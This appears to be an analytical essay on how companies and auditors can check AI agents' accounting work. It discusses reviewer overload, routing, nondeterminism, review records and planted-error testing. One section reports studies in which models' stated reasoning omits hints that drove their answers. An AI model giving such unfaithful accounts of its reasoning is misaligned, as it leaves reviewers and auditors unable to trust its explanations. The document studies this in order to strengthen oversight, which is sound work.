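*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, proposes that companies set a limit on how many items one reviewer can handle in a given period, before reviewers fall behind. Each level of risk would have its own limit. When the load passes the limit, the system would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. The framework calls reviewer overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through.

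The separate limits matter because some items take longer to review than others. If an estimate takes 30 minutes and an invoice match takes five, a reviewer with 120 hours can handle 100 estimates and 840 invoice matches. A single limit of 940 items would let the agent send her 300 estimates, which alone would take 150 hours.

Reid and colleagues suggest several measurements for telling when reviewers are overloaded. Each can mislead when a company looks at it alone:

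| Measurement | A warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age, or how long items wait | Items wait longer each week | It stays low if reviewers speed up and click through |
| Time per item | Reviewers spend less time on similar items | Someone can leave an item open while doing other work |
| Approvals per hour | The number jumps at month-end | Easy items can raise it too |
| Override rate, or how often reviewers reject or change items | It falls as volume rises | It also falls when the AI improves |

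Queue age and time per item are most useful together. Cigna's doctors could have had a very short queue because they spent so little time on each claim. If the queue grows while time per item holds steady, the reviewers are still doing the job and need help. The framework also lists the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the only measurement it lists that directly tests whether they find errors.

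The limit has to take effect automatically, because a reviewer who is behind will be reluctant to stop the agent at year-end, and her manager may be even more reluctant. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent or roll back its actions, but a company could also have the software hold new items once the oldest unreviewed item has waited two days. One person should not be able to raise the limit alone, as with the confidence threshold for auto-posting.

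In accounting, slowing the agent can itself cause a misstatement, because an invoice it hasn't processed by the end of the quarter may be missing from the accounts. The filing deadline is also fixed, so the company cannot pause the work until reviewers catch up, though it can prepare more of it earlier in the month or borrow reviewers for the close. The framework gives no numbers for the limits and no evidence that companies with limits catch more errors. A limit can rule out cases where nobody could have done the review in the time available, but a reviewer with enough time may still trust the AI too much.

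### Sending only the risky items to people

The framework also reduces the number of items people review. Automated rules handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, and people review those that are large, irreversible, unusual or uncertain. Garcia similarly asks what the company can and can't undo. A finance team would usually send a payment to a person, because the money may not come back. An ordinary journal entry can be checked later, since the company can still reverse it before filing its accounts.

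Suppose the reviewer with 120 hours spends 95 of them on the 1,140 items the routing rule ranks as riskiest, and those contain half of the 100 errors. At a detection rate of 70% she finds 35, compared with 10 in a random sample of 1,440. Errors also make up about 4% of her queue instead of 1%, which should make them harder to overlook if the prevalence effect applies to accountants. These gains depend on how well the routing rule finds errors. If it sends her large but simple invoices, she may find fewer errors than she would by choosing at random.

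The other 50 errors are individually small but may add up to a large amount. Suppose each is $2,000. Over a year there are 600 of them. If they are as likely to overstate expenses as to understate them, most cancel out, and the typical net error is about $2,000 × √600, or $49,000. If they all go in the same direction, the total is $1.2 million. For a company where $900,000 is material, only the second case is a material misstatement.

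AI errors are more likely to resemble the second case, because software repeats its mistakes. Small amounts add up quickly when one rule applies to many claims. Cigna's records show that when the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it estimated it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Whether or not those denials were right, no reviewer looking at a single $135 claim would have thought it important.

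The company can meet much of this objection by spending the reviewer's other 25 hours on 300 items chosen at random from the low-risk group. With 50 errors among those 8,860 items, and the same 70% detection rate, she has about a 70% chance of finding at least one in a month. If the fault continues, the chance rises to about 97% within three months. She then has to ask what caused the error and correct every entry with the same fault, because fixing only the one she found would leave the total almost unchanged.

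The objection to sampling is strongest for faults that start in December, shortly before the company closes its books for the year, and for faults the reviewer can't recognize. If she misunderstands the accounting rule in the same way as the person who configured the agent, she will pass every wrong item in the sample. Sampling can't reveal omissions either. For all of these errors, the company still needs a check on the total, such as a month-end variance analysis.

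People who know the routing rule can also exploit it. If the company reviews only invoices above $5,000, a dishonest supplier can bill $48,000 as ten invoices of $4,800. The rule should apply to each supplier's total for the month as well as to each invoice. If an agent splits a large bill into several entries for convenience, the bill could also escape review without anyone intending it.

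## Whether a reviewer must be able to reproduce the AI's reasoning

A reviewer who has enough time for an item still has to decide what to check. Some sceptics would say that she must be able to reproduce the AI's reasoning before she can defend her approval. But people use "reproduce" for four different things. For the $2.1 million freight accrual, a reviewer might try to reproduce:

- the result, by working out December's freight cost herself from the shipments and prices;
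- the output, by giving the same model the same input and seeing whether it returns $2.1 million again;
- the steps, by following which records the agent opened and what it found in them;
- the reason, by finding out what led the model to $2.1 million and not to some other figure.

A reviewer doesn't need the model's reasons for a figure if she has good grounds of her own for accepting it. If the task has one right answer that she can recompute, she needs only the result. If she can't recompute the whole result, she also needs a record of the agent's steps so she can see what it never looked at. A list of the records the freight agent opened, for example, would have shown that it never opened the logistics team's email. Rerunning the model to see whether it gives the same output helps a company test the system, but it is a poor check on a single entry because a model can give the same wrong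 accrual every time.

### A reconciliation, a lease and an impairment

Suppose an AI system reconciles a bank account. The statement shows $1,250,000. Checks worth $85,000 have not cleared, and deposits of $40,000 have not reached the bank, so the ledger should show $1,205,000. The reviewer can do this sum herself, then trace each check and deposit to the next month's statement. She has to trace them because an amount invented to close a gap would also make the total agree. If everything agrees, she does not need to know how the AI matched the items.

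A lease is harder to check. Suppose the AI reads a warehouse contract and reports a ten-year term, with five fixed years and an option to renew for five more. The reviewer can confirm the dates and the option in the contract. But US accounting rules count the renewal period only if the company is reasonably certain to use the option, and the contract doesn't show whether it is. To judge that, she has to ask about the company's plans, or how much it has spent on fitting out the building.

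*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* would split this lease into two pieces of work. It sorts tasks by how someone decides to accept the answer. A reviewer can check some answers by tracing or recalculation because the assumptions are already fixed, while others require a choice between defensible assumptions. Two people applied these rules to 20 invented cases and gave the same label to 18, but they agreed in only 12 that the case was clearly one kind or the other. Many accounting tasks probably mix the two, as the lease does.

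Even tracing a figure to its source can go wrong. In the same paper, a search program looked through three banks' annual reports for 18 figures. One was Barclays' 2024 impairment allowance of £36 million for UK mortgages in Stage 1, the category for loans whose credit risk has not risen significantly. The program's first choice was a page with the right year, unit and wording. That page included £36 million, but as the total of a different table, in which the Stage 1 amount was £7 million. A reviewer who opened the cited page and looked for "36" would have accepted it. A useful citation therefore gives the table, row and column as well as the page.

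An impairment test asks whether an asset is still worth what the accounts show. Suppose the manufacturer once bought a small business, which its accounts carry at $11.5 million. The AI expects $900,000 of cash from it next year, growing by 1.5% a year, and discounts future cash at 9%. The standard formula for steady growth gives

$900,000 / (0.09 − 0.015) = $12.0 million,

so the company records no loss. The reviewer can repeat the division and get the same answer. But if cash grows by only 0.5% a year, the business is worth about $10.6 million and the company has to record a loss of about $900,000.

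Re-performance doesn't tell the reviewer which growth rate is right. If she asks a colleague for a fresh estimate and he chooses 0.5%, she still has to choose between two estimates. To choose, she needs the assumptions behind each figure, the alternatives and their effect on the result, and any evidence against the chosen rate, such as a large customer that has given notice.

The reviewer doesn't need to know why the model chose 1.5%. If the customer contracts and market data support that rate, the estimate is acceptable even if the model copied it from last year's file. Explaining how the model works can't justify a rate that the evidence doesn't support. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* sensibly adds that a model should not both set the range of acceptable values and certify that its own estimate falls inside it.

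### Why identical settings can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same text.

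An AI model given the same prompt twice often doesn't produce the same output. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which the company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so a difference between runs is not necessarily an error.

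The same request can produce different text because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the two 4s are added first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's calculations involve a great many such sums. The server also processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ too. A controller who runs the same reconciliation at noon and at midnight can therefore get different text because the server was handling more requests at noon.

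Engineers can fix this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of the additions doesn't depend on the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same fix to SGLang, a program that companies use to run models. A company that buys its model from a vendor can't apply the fix itself.

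The fix also does not protect against version changes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that different hardware or software can return a different value for the same calculation, and vendors also replace the model. The buyer may not be able to tell exactly which version it used. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* discloses that an OpenAI model was used in preparing the paper and that no public identifier existed for that model's exact weights or training snapshot. An auditor who reruns a December estimate in March could be testing a different model without knowing it.

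### How much outputs vary in financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing client summaries, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each model 16 times per task and setting. At temperature 0, two small models gave identical text every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 12.5% of runs (2 of 16). They conclude that companies should use small models for regulated work.

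That conclusion goes too far. The Qwen model that gave 1,000 identical answers after the fix is about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, so size alone doesn't prevent repetition. The way the provider runs the model is a more likely explanation. The test also counted two texts as different if a single character differed, even where an accountant would find the same figure in both. By the study's own calculation, 16 identical runs are also compatible with a true rate of about 81%.

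For an agent that looks things up, the steps can vary while the decision stays the same. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 100 invented cases, half of them alerts about suspicious transactions and half data errors, and ran each case three times. The score for each case was the share of runs that matched the most common one:

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
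|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Same tools in the same order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Same tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The bottom row is closer to no agreement than it looks, because three completely different runs would still score 33%. Even when all three decisions agreed, the full sequence of steps differed in about two-thirds of cases.

Some of these differences are only in wording, but others change what the agent finds. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. In one run it searched the history of past fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. The agent sent the problem to a person in all three runs, so the difference did no visible harm. But an agent whose searches for a carrier's price notices varied in this way could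 miss the relevant one.

Companies can avoid much of this by fixing the steps in advance. When Khatchadourian had two small models follow a set sequence of four lookups in a reconciliation, the decision, text and lookups repeated exactly in all 99 groups of runs that could be scored. That design suits a bank reconciliation, where the company already knows which records matter, better than an impairment assessment, where the important evidence may be somewhere nobody thought to list.

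Repeating a run also doesn't show that the log is complete. Khatchadourian deleted entries from the logs of 48 runs, removing the first tool call in some copies and every tool call in others. Agreement between repeated runs stayed perfect because every log was missing the same entries. A check for required tools detected the gap in 24 of the 48, while comparing each log with a second record, made by the software that carried out the calls, detected it in all 48. A company that relies on an agent's log as evidence of its steps should therefore also get a record from the accounting system the agent used.

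### Whether stated reasoning matches what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this reasoning faithful when the input influences the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when the input influences the answer by a shortcut that the steps leave out. An unfaithful explanation can be well written and even correct without describing how the model reached its answer.

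Researchers test this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without misleading hints such as a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, or a leaked answer key. If the answer changed to match the hint, the hint had presumably caused the change, and Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Over 41,832 runs, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. An earlier study had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer least often, at 35.5%. The nearest equivalent in accounting is last quarter's figure, which an agent will often have access to.

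It also matters whether the reviewer sees the model's reasoning or only its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed the hint and searched for words related to the hint in the reasoning, which users may never see, and in the answer. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared only in the reasoning, in 32.4% they appeared in both, and in 11.8% in neither. A reviewer who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

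These percentages are rough. The second study counted keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear by chance, and a model can mention a hint without saying that it followed it. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The tests also used quiz questions with planted hints, not accounting work such as accruals. Still, even the best model left out the hint in about one case in ten, and a reviewer can't tell which explanations are incomplete.

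Explanations may be more reliable for long calculations. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but in other cases can be "performative", continuing after the model has settled on an answer. If so, a reviewer has more reason to trust the written steps of a complicated lease calculation than a two-sentence explanation of why an invoice belongs in office supplies.

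A company can keep these explanations, but it shouldn't count them as evidence that an entry is right. Suppose an AI system proposes a 3% allowance for unpaid customer bills and explains that the rate reflects payment history. The explanation is useful because it gives the reviewer a claim to check. If she finds that customers have failed to pay 3% of their bills in recent years, her evidence for the figure is the payment records.

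She can also test what influenced the model. Last year's allowance was also 3%, so she could remove it from the input and run the estimate again. If the estimate rises to 4%, last year's figure probably influenced it. She would need several runs with the figure and several without, since the output might vary anyway.

Gong and colleagues make a similar distinction for payments. In their design, the program that allows or refuses a payment records a fixed code for its decision, and the model's rationale has no authority. An auditor can rerun that program on the stored inputs and get the same decision, even if no one can rerun the model.

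### What a review record should hold

Since the company can't count on rerunning the model, it has to save what it will need later as the work is done. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* proposes a record that starts with the reviewer's own estimate and ends with a signed conclusion. The table applies this record to the impairment test and adds items needed when AI prepares the work.

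| What to keep | In the impairment test | What it lets someone check later |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and settings | The instruction, the figures supplied and the settings as sent | Whether last year's growth rate was in the input |
| Sources | Each document's version, page, table, row and column | Whether the source supports the figure |
| Model version | The name and version the vendor returned, and the date | Whether the company's accuracy tests covered this model |
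| Output | Every attempt, including those the company didn't use | Whether someone reran the estimate until the loss disappeared |
| Reviewer's own estimate | Growth of 0.5% to 1%, written down before she saw the AI's | Whether she changed her mind |
| Reviewer's challenge | "Does 1.5% allow for the customer that gave notice?", with the answer | What she questioned |
| Reason for the conclusion | Why she accepted 1.5%, changed it or refused to decide | Whether her judgment was reasonable |

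Keeping every attempt matters most for estimates. If the model returns 1.5% in one run and 0.5% in another, a manager who wants to avoid a loss can run it until he gets the rate he likes. The reviewer would then see only that estimate, with a good explanation.

The company also has to record what happened, which can differ from what it intended. In Khatchadourian (2026), *Replayable Financial Agents*, some logs showed a temperature of zero for requests that had not specified one. The software also filled in a default when it couldn't read a model's decision, and the logs didn't distinguish these defaults from real answers. An accounting system that did this could record a coding decision that no model or person had made.

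When a reviewer finds a claim that the sources don't support, *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* requires her to record it as an exception, then resolve it, accept it with a reason, or withhold the decision. The paper's example is an invented loan portfolio of 1,000,000 with a 3% chance of default and a 40% loss on default. The record includes the product, 12,000, but no conclusion about the allowance, because nobody has established whether the scenarios behind the number are adequate. A reviewer under pressure at year-end could easily mistake the correct multiplication for a finished estimate.

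A complete record can still be wrong. The paper includes a program that checks whether the record's fields are filled in and consistent. In one test, a record passed even though the text of the claim called for a Stage 1 allowance and the fields requesting and supplying the figure both pointed to a different total. The paper also has no evidence yet that its procedure leads accountants to better judgments. But the record gives an auditor something specific to question, which a signature alone doesn't.

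For a routine bank reconciliation, most of this would waste time, because the reviewer can trace the items and the company can log the prompt, version and output automatically. When the answer depends on judgment, the last three rows of the table are worth a person's time.

### Whether human preparers are any different

Defenders of existing controls have a good reply: human preparers can't replay their reasoning either. No one can rerun the accountant's decision in December to choose 1.5%. If a control required that, no accounting estimate would ever have passed, so sceptics can't reasonably demand it of AI. But the reviewer may still lose something when AI replaces the accountant, because she used to learn things about his work without replaying his reasoning.

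She could question him, and he could tell her something that was not in the file, such as that he hadn't had time to call the largest customer. A model can only draw on what the company gave it, and Young's results are a reason not to take its explanation of its reasoning at face value.

She also knew his track record, and after five year-ends she might have learned that he was too optimistic about sales and careful about costs. Tests on past items can show her how well a model does routine work, but each business has perhaps one goodwill estimate a year, and its accuracy may not be clear for several years. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the model. Employees also leave, but usually at different times.

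A reviewer can remove last year's rate from the model's input and run it again to see whether the output changes. She can't do the same with an accountant who has already seen the rate, so in this respect the model is easier to examine.

The reply is weakest on shared errors. Suppose the company owns three businesses like the one above, and the right growth rate for each is 0.5%. If a different accountant estimates each rate and one of the accountants is a percentage point too optimistic, the company misses a loss of about $900,000. If a single model estimates all three rates and makes the same error each time, the company misses about $2.7 million. People can share an error too, as Citibank's three approvers did. But with three accountants, the reviewer could notice that one was more optimistic than the others and ask why.

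## What evidence would show that a human review works

Auditors also have trouble testing reviews of human-prepared work, a problem the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) discusses at length. PCAOB staff wrote the alert because inspectors kept finding poor audits of internal control. In 46 of the 309 such audits they inspected in 2010 (15%), the auditor lacked enough evidence for an opinion on the controls. In 39 of those 46, the auditor also lacked enough evidence for an opinion on the financial statements. When auditors rely on a control, they test fewer of the underlying transactions, so a poor test of the control can weaken the rest of the audit.

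### How auditors test a person's review

According to the alert, confirming that someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control works. The auditor has to find out whether the review could catch a material error and then whether it worked as intended in the months the auditor selects.

The auditor judges the review's design by asking what the reviewer compares the figures with, how large a difference she investigates, how often she does the review, and whether she is competent to do it. These factors determine how precise the review is. A review that looks for errors is usually more precise than one that only explains differences, and a review of each product line is more precise than a review of the company's total revenue. The auditor also tests whether the reports the reviewer uses are complete and accurate.

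The alert's example is a company with four similar branches. Each month, the branch controllers compare expenses such as wages and utilities with the previous year and the forecast. They investigate differences above a limit set by the chief financial officer, then discuss the results with him. The auditor repeats the comparison for some months and checks whether the same differences appear. The auditor also sits in on some discussions or reads summaries of them, and follows up on what the company corrected.

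Comparing expenses with a budget works when the expenses are easy to predict. The alert warns that the comparison may not be precise enough for complex accounts, where the auditor may have to test other controls as well.

### What inspectors have found since

Auditors still struggle to test whether a review works. In the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), poor testing of controls that involve a review seems to account for roughly 27% to 29% of the deficiencies in ICFR audits in each year from 2022 to 2024, more than any other kind. These figures are shares of deficiencies, so they don't show how often auditors test reviews poorly. In one common failure, the audit team accepted a review of an impairment analysis without evaluating how the reviewer had judged the projected revenue growth. At some smaller companies, audit teams did not test for the risk that one person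 could prepare and post a journal entry without approval.

More recent results look much better. Inspectors list an audit in "Part I.A" of their report if the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*, report that the four largest firms' combined share of audits in Part I.A fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, were at 34% and 33%. At Deloitte, 3 of 64 audits were in Part I.A. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) cites AS 2201 twice, down from 11 times the year before and 13 the year before that.

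None of these figures measures reviews separately from other controls. PwC had six deficient audits, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* attributes them mainly to how the firm tested revenue and long-lived assets, or the controls over them.

Softer inspections may also explain part of the improvement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. It suggests that the PCAOB's new board, or the SEC, may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though the author admits this is speculation. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Some improvement came before the board changed. The PCAOB expected about 19% of randomly chosen audits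 to be in Part I.A for 2024, down from 39% for 2023. The rate for audits chosen for their risk fell only from 40% to 37%.

### Why companies find reviews hard to document

Companies complain that auditors already ask for too much documentation. For *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020) held 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight with those companies' auditors about reviews that depend on judgment, such as deciding whether an estimate is reasonable. The Center for Audit Quality, a policy group for public company auditors, and FEI's research foundation supported the study.

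The companies felt that auditors wanted a record of every piece of data, every discussion and every step in the reviewer's thinking. Because the judgments were subjective, each added detail led to more questions and then more documents. The companies mostly blamed PCAOB inspectors, whose expectations they thought kept changing even though the standards did not. But most interviewees believed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had improved financial reporting.

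The sample is small, and companies have an interest in less paperwork. Fogarty and colleagues did not interview inspectors, who would probably have described the same files as too thin. Both sides could be right, since a reviewer can write three pages on why a growth rate is reasonable and still miss the errors that matter. To learn whether she catches errors, someone has to compare her decisions with the right answers.

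### One accrual review that passes and one that fails

Suppose the manufacturer's AI agent drafts 60 accruals at each month-end, worth about $8 million in total. A misstatement of $900,000 would be material. The controller reviews the accruals on the third working day and signs. At year-end the file holds twelve signatures, all on time. The table shows two reviews that would produce the same twelve signatures.

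| What the auditor examines | Review that passes | Review that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find accruals that are wrong or missing | Explain large changes since last month |
| Precision threshold | She investigates any accrual more than $25,000 from her own estimate, and any gap above $200,000 in the total | She investigates if the total moves by more than 15% |
| Information used | Shipping and receiving reports that the agent can't edit and whose completeness the company tests | A summary that the agent writes |
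| Comparison with independent sources | Shipments at the carrier's current prices, the list of active suppliers, and early invoices | None, only last month's accruals, which the agent also drafted |
| Follow-up of exceptions | A list of differences with the cause and correction of each | "Reviewed, no issues" |
| Model change in August | The company tested the new version on past accruals and told her about it | She didn't know about it |
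| Conclusion | Effective | Not effective |

In the passing review, the controller knows from past invoices that her own estimate of the total is usually within $150,000 of the actual cost. If her estimate and the agent's total are wrong in the same direction, the error could reach $200,000 + $150,000 = $350,000 before she investigates, which is well below $900,000. She needs the limit on the total as well as on each accrual, because 60 accruals that are each $24,000 too low would add up to $1.44 million.

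In the failing review, 15% of $8 million is $1.2 million, so a material error could get through even if she followed the procedure. Lowering the percentage would not be enough. Suppose the company makes 6,000 shipments in both November and December, and the agent prices them at $350 each, or $2.1 million a month. The carrier's December price is $500, so the accrual should be $3 million. The agent's figure is the same as in November, so her comparison shows no difference, whatever limit she uses. The controller in the passing review multiplies 6,000 by $500, sees the $900,000 gap, and asks the logistics team about it.

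The auditor then tests three months, such as March, September and December. In the review that passes, the auditor repeats the September comparison and finds seven differences above $25,000, the same seven that are on the controller's list. The controller corrected five of the drafts and left two unchanged, and the suppliers' documents support her reasons.

In the failing review, the total rose by 4% in September, so the procedure didn't require the controller to investigate anything. She performed the control as designed, and testing more months would not make it effective. The company has a deficiency in design, which is probably a material weakness unless another control, such as a sufficiently precise variance analysis, would catch an error of $900,000.

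The auditor chose months on both sides of the August change because results from before it might not hold afterward. Auditors often test controls in the middle of the year and then update the results to year-end. The PCAOB found that some auditors did this update only by asking whether anything had changed, even for high-risk controls. It warned in an alert that asking is unlikely to be enough after a significant change. In this example, the controller followed the same procedure before and after August, but a new model may make mistakes that she isn't used to looking for. The company can test for this with last year's 720 accruals, because the invoices have since arrived and show what each accrual should have been.

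### What a clean sample can and cannot show

When people review AI-prepared entries every day, an auditor will usually test a sample of the reviews. Suppose the auditor finds no exceptions in *n* randomly chosen items, where an exception is a review that the reviewer skipped or did not perform as designed. At 95% confidence, the exception rate is then no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With no exceptions, this upper bound is 11.3% for 25 items and 4.9% for 60. One exception in the 25 raises it to 17.6%. An auditor would need 299 items with no exceptions to lower the bound to 1%.

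The formula gives the rate of skipped or incomplete reviews, not the rate of missed errors. A reviewer can follow the procedure on all 60 items and miss every error in them, and the auditor would still count no exceptions. The sample may also contain no errors. If the AI gets 1% of entries wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of being entirely correct (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). To find 30 errors, the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 entries and work out the right answer to each.

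The same arithmetic is much more useful when every item in the sample contains an error. If reviewers catch all 25 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 11.3% of errors of that kind.

### How to plant errors and measure the detection rate

A seeded error is a known mistake that the company places in the review queue. The company can also plant faults in the agents' own work. Reid and colleagues suggest corrupting an intermediate result or giving an agent contradictory data, then checking whether the whole system contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. An accounting team could give its agent a shipping report with a week missing to see whether the agent, an automated check or the controller notices, whereas altering the agent's finished draft would test only the reviewer.

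The planted errors should resemble real ones. The company can copy mistakes the agent has made before and add others that would be costly, such as an outdated price, the wrong month or a duplicate bill. It should also remove some accruals from the drafts, because reviewers easily overlook missing entries. The source documents should stay unchanged so that a reviewer who follows the procedure can find each error.

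The number of errors the company plants at a time affects the measured detection rate. Suppose reviewers see 2,000 drafts a month, of which 10 contain real errors. If the company plants errors in another 60 drafts in one month, errors become seven times as common. People generally find a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the measured rate would be higher than in an ordinary month. Planting 5 a month for a year also gives 60 errors, but raises the monthly number only from 10 to 15. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when or in which drafts.

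Suppose they catch 48 of the 60 over the year:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Wrong price or other assumption | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Missing accrual | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Total | 60 | 48 | 80% |

With 60 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 68% to 88%. For the missing accruals it runs from about 30% to 75%, because there are only 15 of them. The company can still conclude that its reviewers need another way to find omissions, such as a list of suppliers that usually send a bill.

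The company can also estimate how many real errors got past the reviewers. If they corrected *F* real errors and their detection rate is *d*, the number they missed is about

*F*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors and corrected 96 real errors during the year, they probably missed about 96 × 0.2/0.8 = 24 real ones. The ends of the confidence interval for the catch rate give a range of 13 to 45. The estimate assumes that real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, so a company that plants only obvious mistakes will overrate its reviewers.

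A planted error that reaches the ledger is a misstatement that the company made on purpose, so it needs a reliable way of taking them out:

1. Internal audit keeps a register of every altered draft together with the correct version. Neither the reviewers nor the agent can read it.
2. The posting software refuses any entry on the register, whoever has approved it.
3. After the reviewer decides, the software records whether she caught the error and returns the correct draft to the queue for a normal review.
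4. Before the books close, someone outside internal audit confirms that every planted error is accounted for (here, 48 caught and 12 missed) and that none is in the ledger. If one is unaccounted for, the close waits.

An employee who could both plant entries and lift the block might also use the register to steal, by slipping in a false invoice and calling it a test if anyone noticed. Whoever plants the errors should therefore be unable to post entries or change the block. Planting errors in live payments is risky because a fault in the block would send out real money. If the agent learns from reviewers' corrections, the company also has to keep corrections of planted errors out of the agent's memory.

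Using the results to punish individual reviewers would probably backfire, because they would warn each other or reject anything slightly unusual. The company should therefore also count how often reviewers object to correct drafts.

An outside auditor may be able to use these results as evidence. The PCAOB lets auditors use other people's tests of a control, depending on how competent and objective those people are and how risky the control is. Internal audit is a better choice to run the program than the controller's own staff, who would be testing their boss. For a high-risk estimate, the auditor would still have to do much of the testing.

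Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. All three of Citibank's approvers misunderstood the same fields on the screen, and a colleague with the same misunderstanding would not have thought to plant an error there.

### Other measurements, and how they mislead

An override rate is more informative when the company also knows the reviewers' detection rate. Suppose reviewers change 20 of 2,000 drafts, and a check shows that 15 changes were right and 5 replaced a correct entry with a wrong one. If reviewers detect 80% of errors, the 15 real corrections imply that the drafts had about 19 errors, of which reviewers missed about 4. They also added 5, so the ledger has about 9 errors instead of 19. The review reduced errors by about 10, so reporting "20 errors corrected" would exaggerate its benefit.

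Time per item can show that a review did not happen. If a person needs at least 15 seconds to open an invoice and compare the amounts, she can't have done so if she approved it in four. A long approval time is weak evidence that a review happened, and if managers announce a minimum time, reviewers may just wait before clicking.

In blind re-performance, a second accountant prepares the entry again from the source documents, without seeing the AI's figure or the reviewer's decision. It can find kinds of errors that nobody would think to plant. But it is a slow way to measure a low error rate. If 0.2% of approved entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing no errors. At 20 minutes an entry, that sample would take 100 hours.

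The second accountant can also repeat the error if she works from the same incomplete documents. For the freight accrual, she would have needed the carrier's email to the logistics team. Two careful people will arrive at different estimates, so the company has to decide in advance how large a difference counts as an error. If it decides afterwards, it will be tempted to call every difference reasonable.

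For most accruals, a later invoice shows what the correct amount was. If the agent drafts $2.1 million, the controller approves $2.9 million and the invoices come to $3 million, her review removed $800,000 of a $900,000 error. A company that keeps the draft, the approved figure and the invoice can make this comparison for every such accrual at little cost. The comparison can be unfair to the controller when the invoice reflects something nobody could have known at month-end, and it comes too late to correct accounts the company has already filed. An impairment test can't be checked this way because no invoice follows it.

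### What companies' disclosures show so far

If reviewers were missing errors in AI-prepared work on a large scale, companies might have begun to report this as a material weakness. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) analyzed 3,307 annual reports for years ending up to 30 June 2025 and found that 238 companies, or 7%, disclosed at least one material weakness. The five main causes were poor documentation, too few skilled accountants, problems with IT systems, poor segregation of duties or control design, and inadequate disclosure controls. KPMG does not describe any weakness that a company blamed on AI-prepared work.

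Of the 238 companies in KPMG's data, 84% had a weakness in how they close their books and prepare their reports, up from 71% the year before. The most common problem there was management review that lacked precision, timeliness or adequate oversight. The data are weak evidence that no reviews of AI-prepared work failed, because KPMG's categories describe what went wrong with the control and not who prepared the entry. If a controller approved an AI's bad accruals without checking them, her company would probably report an imprecise review, and its filing would look like hundreds of others. The period also ended before COSO published its guidance on generative AI, and companies may have used AI less then.

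One disclosure that KPMG quotes shows how hard it would be to tell whether a control failure involved AI. A company reported ineffective automated controls in tools that import and convert data from outside payment processors, so it also judged the manual controls that relied on that data to be ineffective. The wording would fit either ordinary software or a language model.

KPMG's staffing figures may be a better warning. The share of these companies that cited too few accountants or too little expertise rose from 59% to 73% in a year. KPMG attributes the rise partly to a shortage of accounting graduates and to the technical knowledge that heavier use of AI requires. A company short of accountants has the most reason to let an agent prepare its entries, even though it has the fewest people who can check them.
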